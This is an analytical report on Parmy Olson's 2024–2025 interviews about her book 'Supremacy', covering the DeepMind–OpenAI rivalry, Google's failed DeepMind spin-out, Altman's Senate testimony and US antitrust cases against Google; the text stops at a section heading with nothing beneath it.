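# Parmy Olson's interviews and talks about "Supremacy" and the AI race, 2024–2025

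## The book, the author and the record of her appearances

Parmy Olson is a London-based technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. Her book *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World*, published in September 2024, follows two rival entrepreneurs trying to build artificial intelligence as capable as a human being. Over the next fifteen months she talked about the book on podcasts and at events in Britain and the United States. She put the most emphasis on who owns and controls the most powerful AI, and on why both men's plans to keep it out of corporate hands failed.

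Olson reported for Forbes and the Wall Street Journal before she became a columnist, as Roush recounts in *Bloomberg's Olson wins FT's Business Book of the Year* (2024). Her first book, *We Are Anonymous* (2012), followed the hackers of the Anonymous collective. At the Journal she investigated companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. According to the biography in Words on Wire's *Parmy Olson*, she was also the first to report that Google's leading AI lab had secretly tried to separate from the company. *Supremacy* grew out of that story.

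Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded the AI lab DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google later bought it. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He now chairs the lab and is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). His rival in the book is Sam Altman, who dropped out of Stanford, rose through the start-up programme Y Combinator and co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and then tied itself closely to Microsoft, which supplied money and computing power.

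Both men wanted to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of mental tasks that humans can. Olson's definition varied between interviews. She described AGI to one pair of hosts as a system "as smart as, or smarter than, human beings", to another host as AI with the capability of the human brain, and to a third as AI that "surpasses our brains". When the third host brought up consciousness, she replied that definitions differ. The differences matter for forecasts, because a lab could match human intelligence years before it surpassed it. ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a narrower kind of AI that learns from vast amounts of text, mainly by predicting what comes next, and can then produce text of its own.

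### What the book argues

Olson gave the fullest account of the book's origin on the podcast *Just Checking In* (Metacast, *Checking In with Parmy Olson on AI, Chat GPT, and the Race*, 2024). When she first used ChatGPT, she thought it could easily do some professional work. She already knew from her Journal reporting that DeepMind's founders had worried about who would control AI and had failed to protect it. Then she noticed that OpenAI had followed a similar path. Its founders had announced at the launch that freedom from financial obligations would let them focus on benefiting people, but a few years later they aligned themselves with Microsoft. So both labs, though on different continents and with very different leaders, ended up enriching the giant companies they had meant to avoid.

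Her explanation is mostly about cost. Training a large model takes so much computing power that only a few companies own enough. A lab that wants to keep going has to take their money, and those companies answer to shareholders, who want profit and growth. Olson found the same pressure in universities. One professor told her of having only 16 GPUs, the specialised chips that AI models run on; the professor moved to Samsung and got thousands. Even Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial, took money from Google and Amazon.

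In *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024), a transcript from the online journal Tech Policy Press, Olson compared this to a "gravitational pull". She did not accuse either founder of bad faith, and in all three of her fully transcribed interviews she denied that they were "Machiavellian". The comparison to gravity suits the price of computing well enough. It suits DeepMind's failed separation less well, because Google's management refused a plan that it had earlier encouraged, and other managers might have approved it. When Justin Hendrix, the journal's editor, asked whether the labs could ever have kept their ethical vision, Olson thought the outcome was perhaps inevitable in the world as it stands. If she is right, founders' good intentions are a poor safeguard and the limits have to come from elsewhere. That is presumably why she told Hendrix that she would have named the book *Governance*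 if anyone would buy a book with that title.

Olson described the structure of "Supremacy" to Andrew Keen, host of Keen On America. The first half follows the two careers. A middle section covers the ethics of AI research and technology companies' influence over the academics who do it. It includes the story of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics work and lost their jobs in the dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The last quarter is, in her words, "almost like a polemic".

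Keen mentioned that reviewers at the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal thought she had not addressed the ethical questions. Olson completely disagreed, pointed to those later chapters, and said she had almost worried while writing that she was pushing too hard. Other readers had told her she was kind to the founders. Both complaints probably arise because Olson blames a system and gives half the book to the lives of two gifted men, which will seem soft to anyone who wants a culprit.

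*Supremacy* won the £30,000 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award at The Peninsula London on 9 December 2024, The Bookseller reported. The award goes to the book with the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times and chair of the judges, praised Olson for framing the development of AI as a thrilling race. That description fits the first half of the book but leaves out most of its polemic.

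### The appearances and what survives of them

Recordings exist for most of Olson's public remarks about the book. The written record is much more uneven, which limits what anyone can safely attribute to her.

Three programmes published complete public transcripts: *Just Checking In*, *Keen On America* and Tech Policy Press. Hendrix describes his as lightly edited. They contain the usual transcription errors. The linguist Emily Bender appears as "Binder" in Hendrix's transcript, and Suleyman once becomes "Solomon" in Keen's. These errors don't affect Olson's arguments, but they are a reason to check names and figures. The timing is a bigger limitation, because all three conversations took place in October and November 2024, before the prize and within about six weeks of one another. If Olson changed her mind about something in 2025, these transcripts would not show it.

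For seven other conversations the open written record consists of show notes, the summaries that hosts or producers write to advertise an episode:

- AI-Curious' *Open AI's Shift from Non-Profit to Big Tech* (2024)
- London Futurists' *The race for AI supremacy, with Parmy Olson* (2024)
- Financial Times' *Business Book of the Year* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Behind the Money*
- Zeus Capital's *A Different Perspective with Parmy Olson, author of Supremacy*
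- Future of Life Institute's *From Research Labs to Product Companies*
- Jimmy's Jobs of the Future's *The $800 Million Deal That Changed AI Forever*
- Carter and Saville (2025), in *Parmy Olson*, an episode of the podcast *Why Invest?*

The Financial Times also lists a transcript of its episode, on its subscription site.

Show notes are decent evidence of the topics discussed but weak evidence of Olson's opinions. The Future of Life Institute's chapter list, for example, shows about seven minutes on whether the labs' mission has changed and two on the role of regulators, but the headings don't give her views. Zeus Capital's producers write that host and guest "together" explored job losses and people's emotional dependence on chatbots, so a reader cannot tell who raised either worry or how seriously Olson took it. The London Futurists notes are the least detailed of the three, introducing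 the book and its two protagonists without describing her answers.

Bare programme entries are weaker evidence still, because organisers write them before the event. Pi Capital's *AI, social media, and the future of tech regulation* (2025) announces a breakfast talk, and Black Seed's *Who's really winning the AI race?* announces an evening event in Brixton, south London. The *Words on a Wire* page has a biography of Olson but no account of the conversation.

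Her earliest known appearance shows why little should be read into such entries. SRI, a research institute in California, advertised a discussion between Olson and Karen Myers, the head of its Artificial Intelligence Center, but the page it posted afterwards, SRI's *PARC Forum*, names Patrick Lincoln instead of Myers. That page has a video and a single sentence from Olson, who says, in effect, that things depend on whether anyone invests in safeguards. The announcement omits the year, which comes from a calendar listing, Bay Area Science's *Supremacy* (2024).

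Keen's interview took place close to the US election of 5 November 2024, since he opened it by saying the Nobel Prizes were about three weeks earlier. The Brixton evening's organisers and *Jimmy's Jobs of the Future* both introduce Olson as the prizewinner, so both appearances came after 9 December 2024. The Brixton evening had taken place by mid-November 2025, and the podcast was out by December 2025.

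| Date | Programme or event | Host or partner | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | PARC Forum, Palo Alto | Patrick Lincoln | Programme entry and one quoted sentence from SRI, with a video |
| 4 October 2024 | *Just Checking In*, podcast, 42 minutes | Becky Buckman and Keyana Corliss | Full transcript at Metacast |
| 10 October 2024 | *AI-Curious*, podcast | Jeff Wilser | Show notes from AI-Curious |
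| 29 October 2024 | *London Futurists*, podcast, 47 minutes | David Wood and Calum Chace | Show notes from London Futurists |
| About the week of the US election, November 2024 | *Keen On America*, podcast | Andrew Keen | Full transcript from Keen On America |
| 17 November 2024 | Tech Policy Press, podcast | Justin Hendrix | Full transcript, lightly edited, from Hendrix |
| 1 January 2025 | *Behind the Money*, podcast, 28 minutes | Andrew Hill | Show notes from the Financial Times; transcript on its subscription site |
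| 1 April 2025 | *A Different Perspective*, podcast | "Nick", for Zeus Capital | Show notes from Zeus Capital |
| 24 June 2025 | Morning talk | Pi Capital | Programme entry from Pi Capital |
| 14 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute podcast | Gus Docker | Show notes and chapter list from the Future of Life Institute |
| Between December 2024 and November 2025 | Evening at Black Seed, Brixton | Suli Breaks | Programme entry from Black Seed |
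| Between December 2024 and December 2025 | *Jimmy's Jobs of the Future*, podcast | Jimmy McLoughlin | Show notes and chapter list from Jimmy's Jobs of the Future |
| 3 December 2025 | *Why Invest?*, podcast, 40 minutes | James Carter and Tom Saville | Show notes from Carter and Saville |
| Undated | *Words on a Wire* | Will Rose | Programme entry from Words on a Wire |

The table is surely incomplete. It has no television interview or literary festival, and short broadcast slots often leave no web page. I left out three candidates. Nebraska Public Media's *The AI technology race* (2025) is a radio book discussion, with no sign that Olson took part. The other two fall outside 2024–2025. SXSW London (2026) bills her for its 2026 festival in a piece on "technofeudalists". She was also a speaker at the Connected Life Summit, which met at the Oxford Union on 25 June 2026, according to Oxford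 Internet Institute's *Connected Life 2026* (2026).

### Who was asking

The hosts' questions reflected their work. Buckman and Corliss, who work in technology communications, asked what office staff should do when employers push them to use ChatGPT and the underlying model may be biased. They also talked about being women in the industry. Hendrix, who works at a policy journal, steered the conversation towards monopoly and oversight. Keen was more interested in personalities and spent a good part of the hour on whether Hassabis is as nice as he seems.

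Wood and Chace are futurists, and Chace has written a book about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic and existential risks, which could kill enormous numbers of people or end humanity. Docker's episode covered the difficulties safety teams face inside the labs. McLoughlin's programme is about careers, and roughly twenty minutes of the episode covered work, graduates and which jobs AI might eliminate.

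After the prize, a larger share of Olson's hosts came from finance. They included Zeus Capital, an investment firm; Pi Capital, a private investors' club; and Carter and Saville, who manage money at W1M Wealth Management. Carter and Saville asked about a possible AI investment bubble, Europe's funding gap and Chinese open-source models. Hill's interview had a different slant because his newspaper had just given Olson the award.

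The prominence of jobs or bubbles in the 2025 material is therefore weak evidence that Olson's own interests had shifted. The loss of the labs' founding missions is more likely to be her own theme, because the notes from AI-Curious, Zeus Capital and the Future of Life Institute all mention it, though all three were promoting a conversation about the same book.

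## The Keen On America interview: two founders, DeepMind's failed exit and Google's delay

Olson bases her claim that both labs lost their founding missions to Big Tech on the lives of two founders and one failed negotiation, all of which she discussed with Andrew Keen in November 2024. Keen began by suggesting that Hassabis was the nice one and that Altman was closer to Elon Musk, the Tesla chief executive who helped found OpenAI.

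### Prestige and product

When Keen wondered on Keen On America whether Altman and Hassabis, two clever men in a male industry, might be more alike than different, Olson thought more set them apart. She said Altman wants to grow his power and influence, while prestige matters more to Hassabis. Hassabis had wanted a Nobel Prize for years, and he told his engineers that DeepMind would measure its success by winning two or three over the next ten years. The company was also hierarchical. Scientists with PhDs were the "rockstars" and got time with Hassabis, while other staff did not. At OpenAI anyone could walk in and talk to Altman. He spent about a third of his time on recruitment, often interviewing candidates himself for hours, and he hired engineers, hackers and former start-up founders from Y Combinator.

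The contrast is a bit too neat. Olson said OpenAI "wasn't made up of research scientists with PhDs", but its co-founder and long-time chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was a research scientist with a PhD. Sebastian Mallaby, a former Financial Times journalist, also gives a different account of Hassabis in his 2026 biography, *The Infinity Machine*. According to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an important theme of the biography is that Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist who values knowledge for its own sake and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein. Aiming for a Nobel Prize is consistent with both accounts, and wanting to surpass Einstein also involves ambition.

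In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told Mounk that Hassabis is "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field". Mallaby had asked Hassabis for about 30 hours of conversation, and that much access can make a biographer sympathetic. DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, sounded more like Olson's sources. One engineer said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the area where the Gemini models are made, and a former employee called him "known but not seen". A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis is often in the London office.

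When she spoke to Hendrix, Olson traced both founders' characters back to adolescence. The principal of Altman's private school in St. Louis told her that Altman was the best student he had ever taught. At a school assembly, Altman said he was gay and asked for support for other gay students. When a Christian group boycotted the assembly, he complained to the principal that its members should be counted as absent. Olson saw this as part of a habit of going straight to whoever is in charge, which later helped him with Paul Graham of Y Combinator and with heads of government.

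Hassabis was a chess champion at 13. At a tournament, he thought the players were wasting brain power that could go into curing disease, and he settled on AI as his own way of doing something about it. His first company made games to show off AI. Olson says they were too technically ambitious and rather boring to play, and the company closed. These are good stories, but a biographer who knows how a career turned out can usually find early episodes that fit it.

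### The sale

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman planned DeepMind over lunches at Carluccio's, an Italian restaurant near University College London. Legg told Olson that they felt they couldn't discuss AGI at the university, because in 2010 it was a fringe idea that could get a scientist ridiculed. They struggled to raise money in Britain. Musk was an early investor, and Peter Thiel, an American venture capitalist, supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million they raised, according to the article *DeepMind and Google*.

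DeepMind then hired many of the best researchers in deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on examples. Facebook, Google and Microsoft tried to poach them at two or three times the pay, and Hassabis concluded that he needed a big company's money, or a buyer. Facebook offered $800 million, but the founders wanted a partly independent ethics board with legal control of any AGI they built. Mark Zuckerberg refused, and the deal fell through. Google agreed to the board and bought the company for $650 million, which by Olson's figures was $150 million less than Facebook had offered.

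Olson told Keen that Google bought DeepMind in 2015. The purchase was in January 2014, for $600 million according to *DeepMind and Google*, so the price she gave may also be slightly off. She also said that the ethics board "never actually happened", which is nearly right. Mallaby told Mounk that it met once, in 2015, and that the meeting was a disaster because Musk, who chaired it, had set up OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. Suleyman warned the others that people who lost their jobs to AI would come after its makers with pitchforks, and Eric Schmidt of Google answered that new jobs replace old ones. The correction does little to weaken Olson's argument, because one bad meeting fell far short of legal control of AGI.

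### The planned exit

The founders got a second chance when Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet, and let some units become separate businesses, such as Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. Google told them DeepMind could do the same. In Olson's account, events then went as follows:

1. The founders spent years with lawyers designing a new type of company, whose board of eminent outsiders would keep AGI out of any one corporation's hands. They approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, and Olson told Hendrix that some of the people they asked had agreed to serve.
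2. They flew the entire staff to Scotland and announced the plan.
3. Google said yes. It signed a term sheet, a document setting out the main points of a deal, under which it would give the new organisation $15 billion over ten years.
4. During the pandemic, Google's executives told Hassabis that DeepMind could not leave and that they would draw it in closer.
5. Hassabis broke the news at a meeting of the whole staff, most of whom were very disappointed.

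Olson wasn't sure whether that meeting took place in April 2020 or April 2021, but her earlier work shows it was 2021. She broke the story in May 2021, and according to the notes for a podcast she recorded about it, The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, the talks had ended the previous month. She called the planned company a "general interest corporation" when speaking to Keen and a "global interest corporation" when speaking to Hendrix. "Global" is more likely, since she described it to Hendrix as an organisation in the style of the United Nations.

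The story grew between 2021 and 2024. The Verge summarised her Journal report in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. According to that summary, DeepMind asked for something like nonprofit status, and Google refused, arguing that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. DeepMind had lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019 alone. A review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind in future. DeepMind's spokesperson said only that the company had "explored different structures" and still had operational autonomy.

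The term sheet, which Olson found while reporting for the book, makes Google look worse because the company had put its agreement in writing before backing out. But term sheets often aren't binding, and Olson did not tell Keen whether this one was.

Mallaby's reporting supports the core of Olson's account. He obtained leaked documents about the negotiations, which were code-named Project Mario and lasted three years. He says they failed because a profit-making company could not accept outsiders having a say over its proprietary technology. In her 2021 report, Olson had stressed the money Google had already spent. The two explanations are compatible, since an owner that has spent heavily on a technology has more reason to want control of it.

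The $15 billion deserves more attention than Keen gave it. It comes to $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019. All of it was to come from Google, so the new board would have had authority over a lab that still depended on Google for funding.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Keen credited the technology behind ChatGPT to Geoffrey Hinton and a team in Toronto. Olson corrected him, saying that Hinton had contributed to deep learning but that a different group, at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, invented the Transformer. This neural network design lets a model weigh each word in a passage against the others, and it trains well on enormous amounts of text. Google's researchers published it, as was normal in the field, and OpenAI built its language models on it. One person told Olson that this was like "playing with Google's toys". People at OpenAI were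 scared that Google was about to release the same thing.

Google had language models but kept them in-house. Olson's main explanation was the innovator's dilemma, in which a successful company holds back a new product because it would damage the old one. Olson said Google gets about 80 per cent of its revenue from advertising, and people with a good chatbot might stop using Google search. Managers also worried that a chatbot would give toxic or crazy answers in public and hurt the company's reputation.

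DeepMind didn't fill the gap. Suleyman was interested in language models a couple of years before ChatGPT, but Hassabis preferred to train AI on games, and this caused some tension between them. DeepMind's great public success was at the board game Go. (Olson compared it to IBM's Watson beating Garry Kasparov at chess. The machine that beat him was Deep Blue.)

Either of Olson's reasons would explain the delay, but Google's behaviour after ChatGPT suggests that advertising mattered more. Once a rival had a popular chatbot, holding back no longer protected search, and Google moved fast. It declared a "code red" and in April 2023 merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. This inference is uncertain because ChatGPT's mistakes had also got the public used to chatbots that go wrong,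 which made embarrassing errors less damaging.

Better evidence comes from 2026. Google had caught up by late 2025, when its Gemini 3 model led OpenAI to declare its own code red. Google then fell behind again, and if one DeepMind engineer is right, its search business had held it back a second time. The engineer told Nolan that Google had been busy protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while competitors pulled ahead in coding and in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

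### Does gravity explain too much?

Much of what has happened since the interview fits Olson's comparison of Big Tech to gravity. When Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, Google did not appoint a new chief executive. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, which Google disputes.

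Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start a company that might make decisions against its "purist financial interests". Google has invested in the company and will supply its computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), so even people who leave Google to escape commercial pressure apparently still need its support.

The comparison to gravity is too loose because it fits nearly any outcome, including both DeepMind's sale and its failed attempt to leave. A fairer test is whether labs with similar costs behave alike, and in 2026 they didn't. Google signed a deal in April that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and OpenAI, xAI and others signed similar ones. Anthropic, which also depends on money from Google and Amazon, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons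 and mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. The cost of computing therefore explains rather well who ends up owning or funding the labs, but it explains much less about what a lab will refuse to do once it has the money.

It also leaves out luck and personality. By Olson's own account, DeepMind's early freedom depended on Hassabis's bond with Google co-founder Larry Page, who believed in AGI and trusted him. When Page stepped down, Hassabis lost his link to Google's top leadership. Mallaby puts more weight on rivalry. OpenAI's founders meant to be safer than DeepMind, Anthropic's founders meant to be safer than OpenAI, and each new lab sped up the race it had set out to make safe. That could have happened even if computing were cheap.

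Olson's view that neither man had bad intentions is harder to check. She told Hendrix that Altman leans towards regulators and controversy to "inoculate himself" against later trouble. That sounds fairly calculating, though he could still have meant what he said about benefiting humanity.

When Keen raised the reviewers' complaint about ethics, he asked whether passing judgement was even Olson's job, but she didn't use that as an excuse. She pointed to her later chapters and argued that academics judge AI by its capability and power, and neglect fairness, justice and human well-being, because Big Tech "completely" funds the field. That is too strong, since governments and charities also pay for AI research, but the companies' influence is real. Her reply is a good answer to the charge that the book has no ethics in it, though it might not satisfy a reader who wanted to know whether anybody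 should be building AGI at all.

### Hassabis's prospects and the missing third lab

Olson told Keen there was "every possibility" that Hassabis would become Google's next chief executive, a claim the programme put in its introduction. She had heard this from former DeepMind and Google executives. Her one doubt was whether he would want to move his family to Silicon Valley.

The forecast hasn't come true, and it looks less likely than it did. Pichai is still in charge, and Hassabis has moved away from running things. Martin Peers, in The Information's *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (2026), played down the change because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind from day to day while Hassabis acted as its public face. But that also counts against the forecast, since it suggests that Hassabis, the "Mr. AI" of Olson's interview, ran less of DeepMind than his title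 implied. Olson was right to bring up geography. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View, and DeepMind engineers described a long shift of power towards California, though Google denies it.

The idea of the AI race as a contest between Hassabis and Altman is also out of date. Olson mentioned Anthropic to Keen only in passing, as the maker of Claude, but in 2026 Mounk called Anthropic "in some ways the leader of the pack". In August the head of the testing company Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's best released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Google has since released Gemini 4 and is back among the leaders. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI.

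The pairing holds up better as history, because DeepMind and OpenAI were the two labs that mattered most in the years before ChatGPT. But a full account also has to include Musk, who invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it with Tesla stock, co-founded OpenAI out of fear of Google, and tried to take OpenAI over. Olson expected him to steer AI policy under Donald Trump.

### "Rapture for nerds"

Olson was more sceptical about AGI itself in her conversation with Hendrix. He asked whether these men were creating a new religion, and she agreed "100%". One of her sources had grown up Southern Baptist and later joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He called AGI "rapture for nerds", after the belief that God will take the faithful to heaven. Nobody could say what AGI would look like or when it would come. At DeepMind, Olson said, Hassabis always put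 it five to ten years away. A former executive remembered managers there saying, quite seriously, that they didn't need to worry about raising money because AGI would abolish the economy.

When Hendrix asked whether to take the claims seriously, Olson gave a milder answer than the religious comparison suggests. She mostly doubted the term "AGI". She expected that within ten years somebody would combine language, reasoning and image models with robotics into a system with general abilities, that some people would call it AGI, and that everyone else would then go along with it.

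DeepMind's founders have since become much more definite about when AGI will arrive. Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that it felt "close at hand". In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that he expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent.

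These forecasts count against the comparison with the rapture because the predicted date has moved closer. A date that always stayed five years off would deserve suspicion. By Olson's account, Hassabis was saying within ten years in 2024, and two years later he was saying two or three. But the forecasters have an interest in the answer. A news report carried by Euronext noted that Hassabis gave the nearness of AGI as his reason for changing jobs, at a time when his lab was missing deadlines. The language can also still sound like scripture. According to the LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he places humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to transform everything.

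Olson's point about definitions has held up better. Hassabis has proposed a demanding test for AGI, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar. The two founders could therefore disagree about whether the same system was AGI, and going by Legg's odds, that could happen before 2028.

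## The Tech Policy Press interview: regulation, break-ups and what followed

If the founders of AI labs can't keep their technology out of the hands of a few giant companies, governments might have to. In November 2024 Hendrix asked Olson whether governments would contain those companies or give in to their promises. Olson had no definitive answer, but she thought Sam Altman had won lawmakers over far too easily. She put her hopes in competition law and the European Union.

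### Altman before the Senate

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Olson remembered one senator asking, "Sam, would you like to be the regulator?" and Altman declining because he liked his job. She thought this showed a strange dependence on Silicon Valley, at a hearing meant to address Congress's worries about AI.

Her memory was close to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. In it, U.S. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency with the power to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified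 to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, and the room laughed.

Kennedy asked about qualifications, and he may have been half joking. The next exchange suits Olson's argument better than the line she remembered, because a senator was inviting the head of a company to suggest who should regulate it. Kennedy asked who else would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations.

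Other senators were tougher. Marsha Blackburn pressed Altman on paying musicians whose work AI imitates. Amy Klobuchar complained that ChatGPT had invented an address for a polling place, and Lindsey Graham asked whether people harmed by AI could sue. Congress still had not passed a general AI law when Olson spoke to Hendrix eighteen months later.

Olson saw the testimony as part of a campaign. After ChatGPT's release, Altman also toured Europe, meeting heads of state and leaders of the European Commission. The response was overwhelmingly positive because he seemed to want regulation. Olson found this odd, since company bosses normally want as little regulation as possible.

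Altman's U.S. Senate testimony gives a reason for suspicion that Olson didn't mention. When Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he said it was meant for AI on the way to AGI, and that today's models didn't need it. He was asking for strict rules on a future product that wouldn't apply to OpenAI's existing one. But Gary Marcus, a professor who often criticises the AI companies, supported a new agency, and IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed one, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that Altman's proposal was a trick.

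Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential", and the subject was now how to beat China. Altman told Ted Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". The lawmakers' friendliness fits Olson's account, although fear of China was not among the motives she gave Hendrix.

Olson said technology companies can afford an army of lobbyists and have become "modern day utilities" that governments rely on too. She gave the example of Elon Musk, who had a direct line to the Pentagon through his Starlink satellites and whose rocket company had become "the new NASA". Ordinary people depend on technology companies just as much. Olson recalled that the journalist Kashmir Hill once tried to live for a week without the biggest ones and couldn't do her job, because even unrelated websites ran on Amazon's servers.

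Olson thought regulation had to come early. Governments let social media companies grow without proper checks, and the results included conspiracy theories, polarisation and mental health problems among teenagers. Once people depend on a service, she said, it becomes very hard to regulate. She hoped society had learned this but doubted that the public had, because people adopt whatever is convenient.

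Several senators had drawn the same lesson in 2023. Chris Coons said Congress had "demonstrably failed" to regulate social media and must not be as late with AI. Altman disputed the comparison. He said that someone using ChatGPT is alone with a tool, and that whatever it writes still has to spread by other means. That distinction is fair for election lies, but it helps less with people's attachment to AI companions, the harm Olson said fascinated her most, because that attachment doesn't need an audience.

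### Fines and the $8 trillion

Olson told Hendrix that fines "just don't work" because big technology companies treat them as a cost of doing business. She recalled that Facebook's shares rose after a $5 billion fine, though she wasn't sure whether the European Commission or the US Department of Justice had imposed it. In fact, the Federal Trade Commission imposed it in 2019 over privacy.

She had also calculated that the six biggest technology companies gained $8 trillion in market value in the two years after ChatGPT's release. *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, Olson's written summary of her book for the Next Big Idea Club, put their total value at nearly $16 trillion, so it had roughly doubled. At that rate, together they gained $5 billion about every eleven hours.

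The comparison is memorable but a little unfair, because a company pays a fine in cash, while its market value belongs to shareholders and can disappear. Facebook's share price is also weaker evidence than Olson suggested, because investors had expected the fine for months and were probably relieved that nothing worse came with it.

A figure from the competition case against Google supports Olson's argument better. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default on people's devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). A company willing to spend that much every year to protect a business is unlikely to change its behavior because of a single $5 billion fine.

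Olson hoped for a structural remedy, a court order that makes a company sell or separate part of its business. Google might have to give up its Chrome browser or advertising technology, and she thought this could make the market more competitive and limit the company's power.

### Forecast: a Google break-up was plausible

Olson said that a year earlier, anyone who talked about breaking up Google would have been laughed out of the room, but she now called a break-up "certainly plausible". She thought the Justice Department would find it really hard to achieve one alone, and that the odds would improve if Judge Amit Mehta ordered a break-up in August 2025 and the European Commission also pushed for one.

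Mehta had already ruled, in August 2024, that Google's payments for default placement broke the law. Days after Olson's interview came out, the Justice Department formally asked him to make Google sell Chrome. He refused in September 2025, writing that the plaintiffs "overreached", and also rejected a conditional sale of Google's Android operating system (ruling text in Picker, 2025, *Antitrust*).

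Mehta instead ordered milder changes, listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. Google may no longer sign exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It must share some search data with competitors and offer them search results and adverts while they develop their own. It can still pay for default placement if the deals aren't exclusive.

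According to Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Mehta allowed the payments because a ban would hurt partners such as Apple and because AI was already threatening Google's monopoly in search. Olson had also described the AI search company Perplexity to Keen as "real, viable competition". Mehta's reasoning about AI is still awkward for her, because the AI boom that she thought was entrenching the giants helped persuade him to go easier on one of them. The government responds that Google can use its monopoly profits to crush these new competitors before they grow.

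In the second case, on advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally forced publishers to use its ad-management tool, DFP, if they wanted access to AdX, the exchange where advertisers bid for space on websites. But on 2 September 2026 she rejected a sale of AdX, along with a possible later sale of most of DFP, in a two-page order (PPC Land, 2026). Google has to change how AdX operates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge allows Google to avoid breakup in win against DOJ*.

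Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* put the US authorities' record on breaking up big technology companies at 0–3. The third defeat came in 2025, in the case against Meta.

Appeals are unlikely to lead to the forecast break-up in search. Google filed notice of its appeal in January 2026, and the government followed in February (Berg, 2026, *DOJ, AGs Lodge Cross-Appeal Over Google Search Remedies*). But in its brief of 21 October, the government asks only for a ban on the default payments and doesn't try to revive the sale of Chrome. Both sides wanted the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). A break-up is a little more likely in advertising, because the Justice Department at first left open whether it would appeal against Brinkema's refusal (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix,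 Leaves Room For Appeal*).

Olson's comments about a break-up were reasonable when she made them, but no break-up has happened. She never said one was probable, and she was right that the Justice Department would struggle. European pressure came mainly through fines. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology, the kind of penalty she had dismissed.

It's also doubtful that the break-up she wanted would have solved the problem in her book. If Google had sold Chrome or AdX, it would still have had Google DeepMind and its data centres. The sale would have hurt Google's advertising income, which helps pay for its AI, but only indirectly and perhaps not by much. Mehta's milder order addresses AI more directly, because it covers agreements for Gemini and lets some AI companies use Google's search data. Vaheesan, whose employer, the Open Markets Institute,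 filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, thinks the judges left Google with the same means it had used to break the law, which seems right at least for default payments.

### Forecast: the EU AI Act would bite by August 2026

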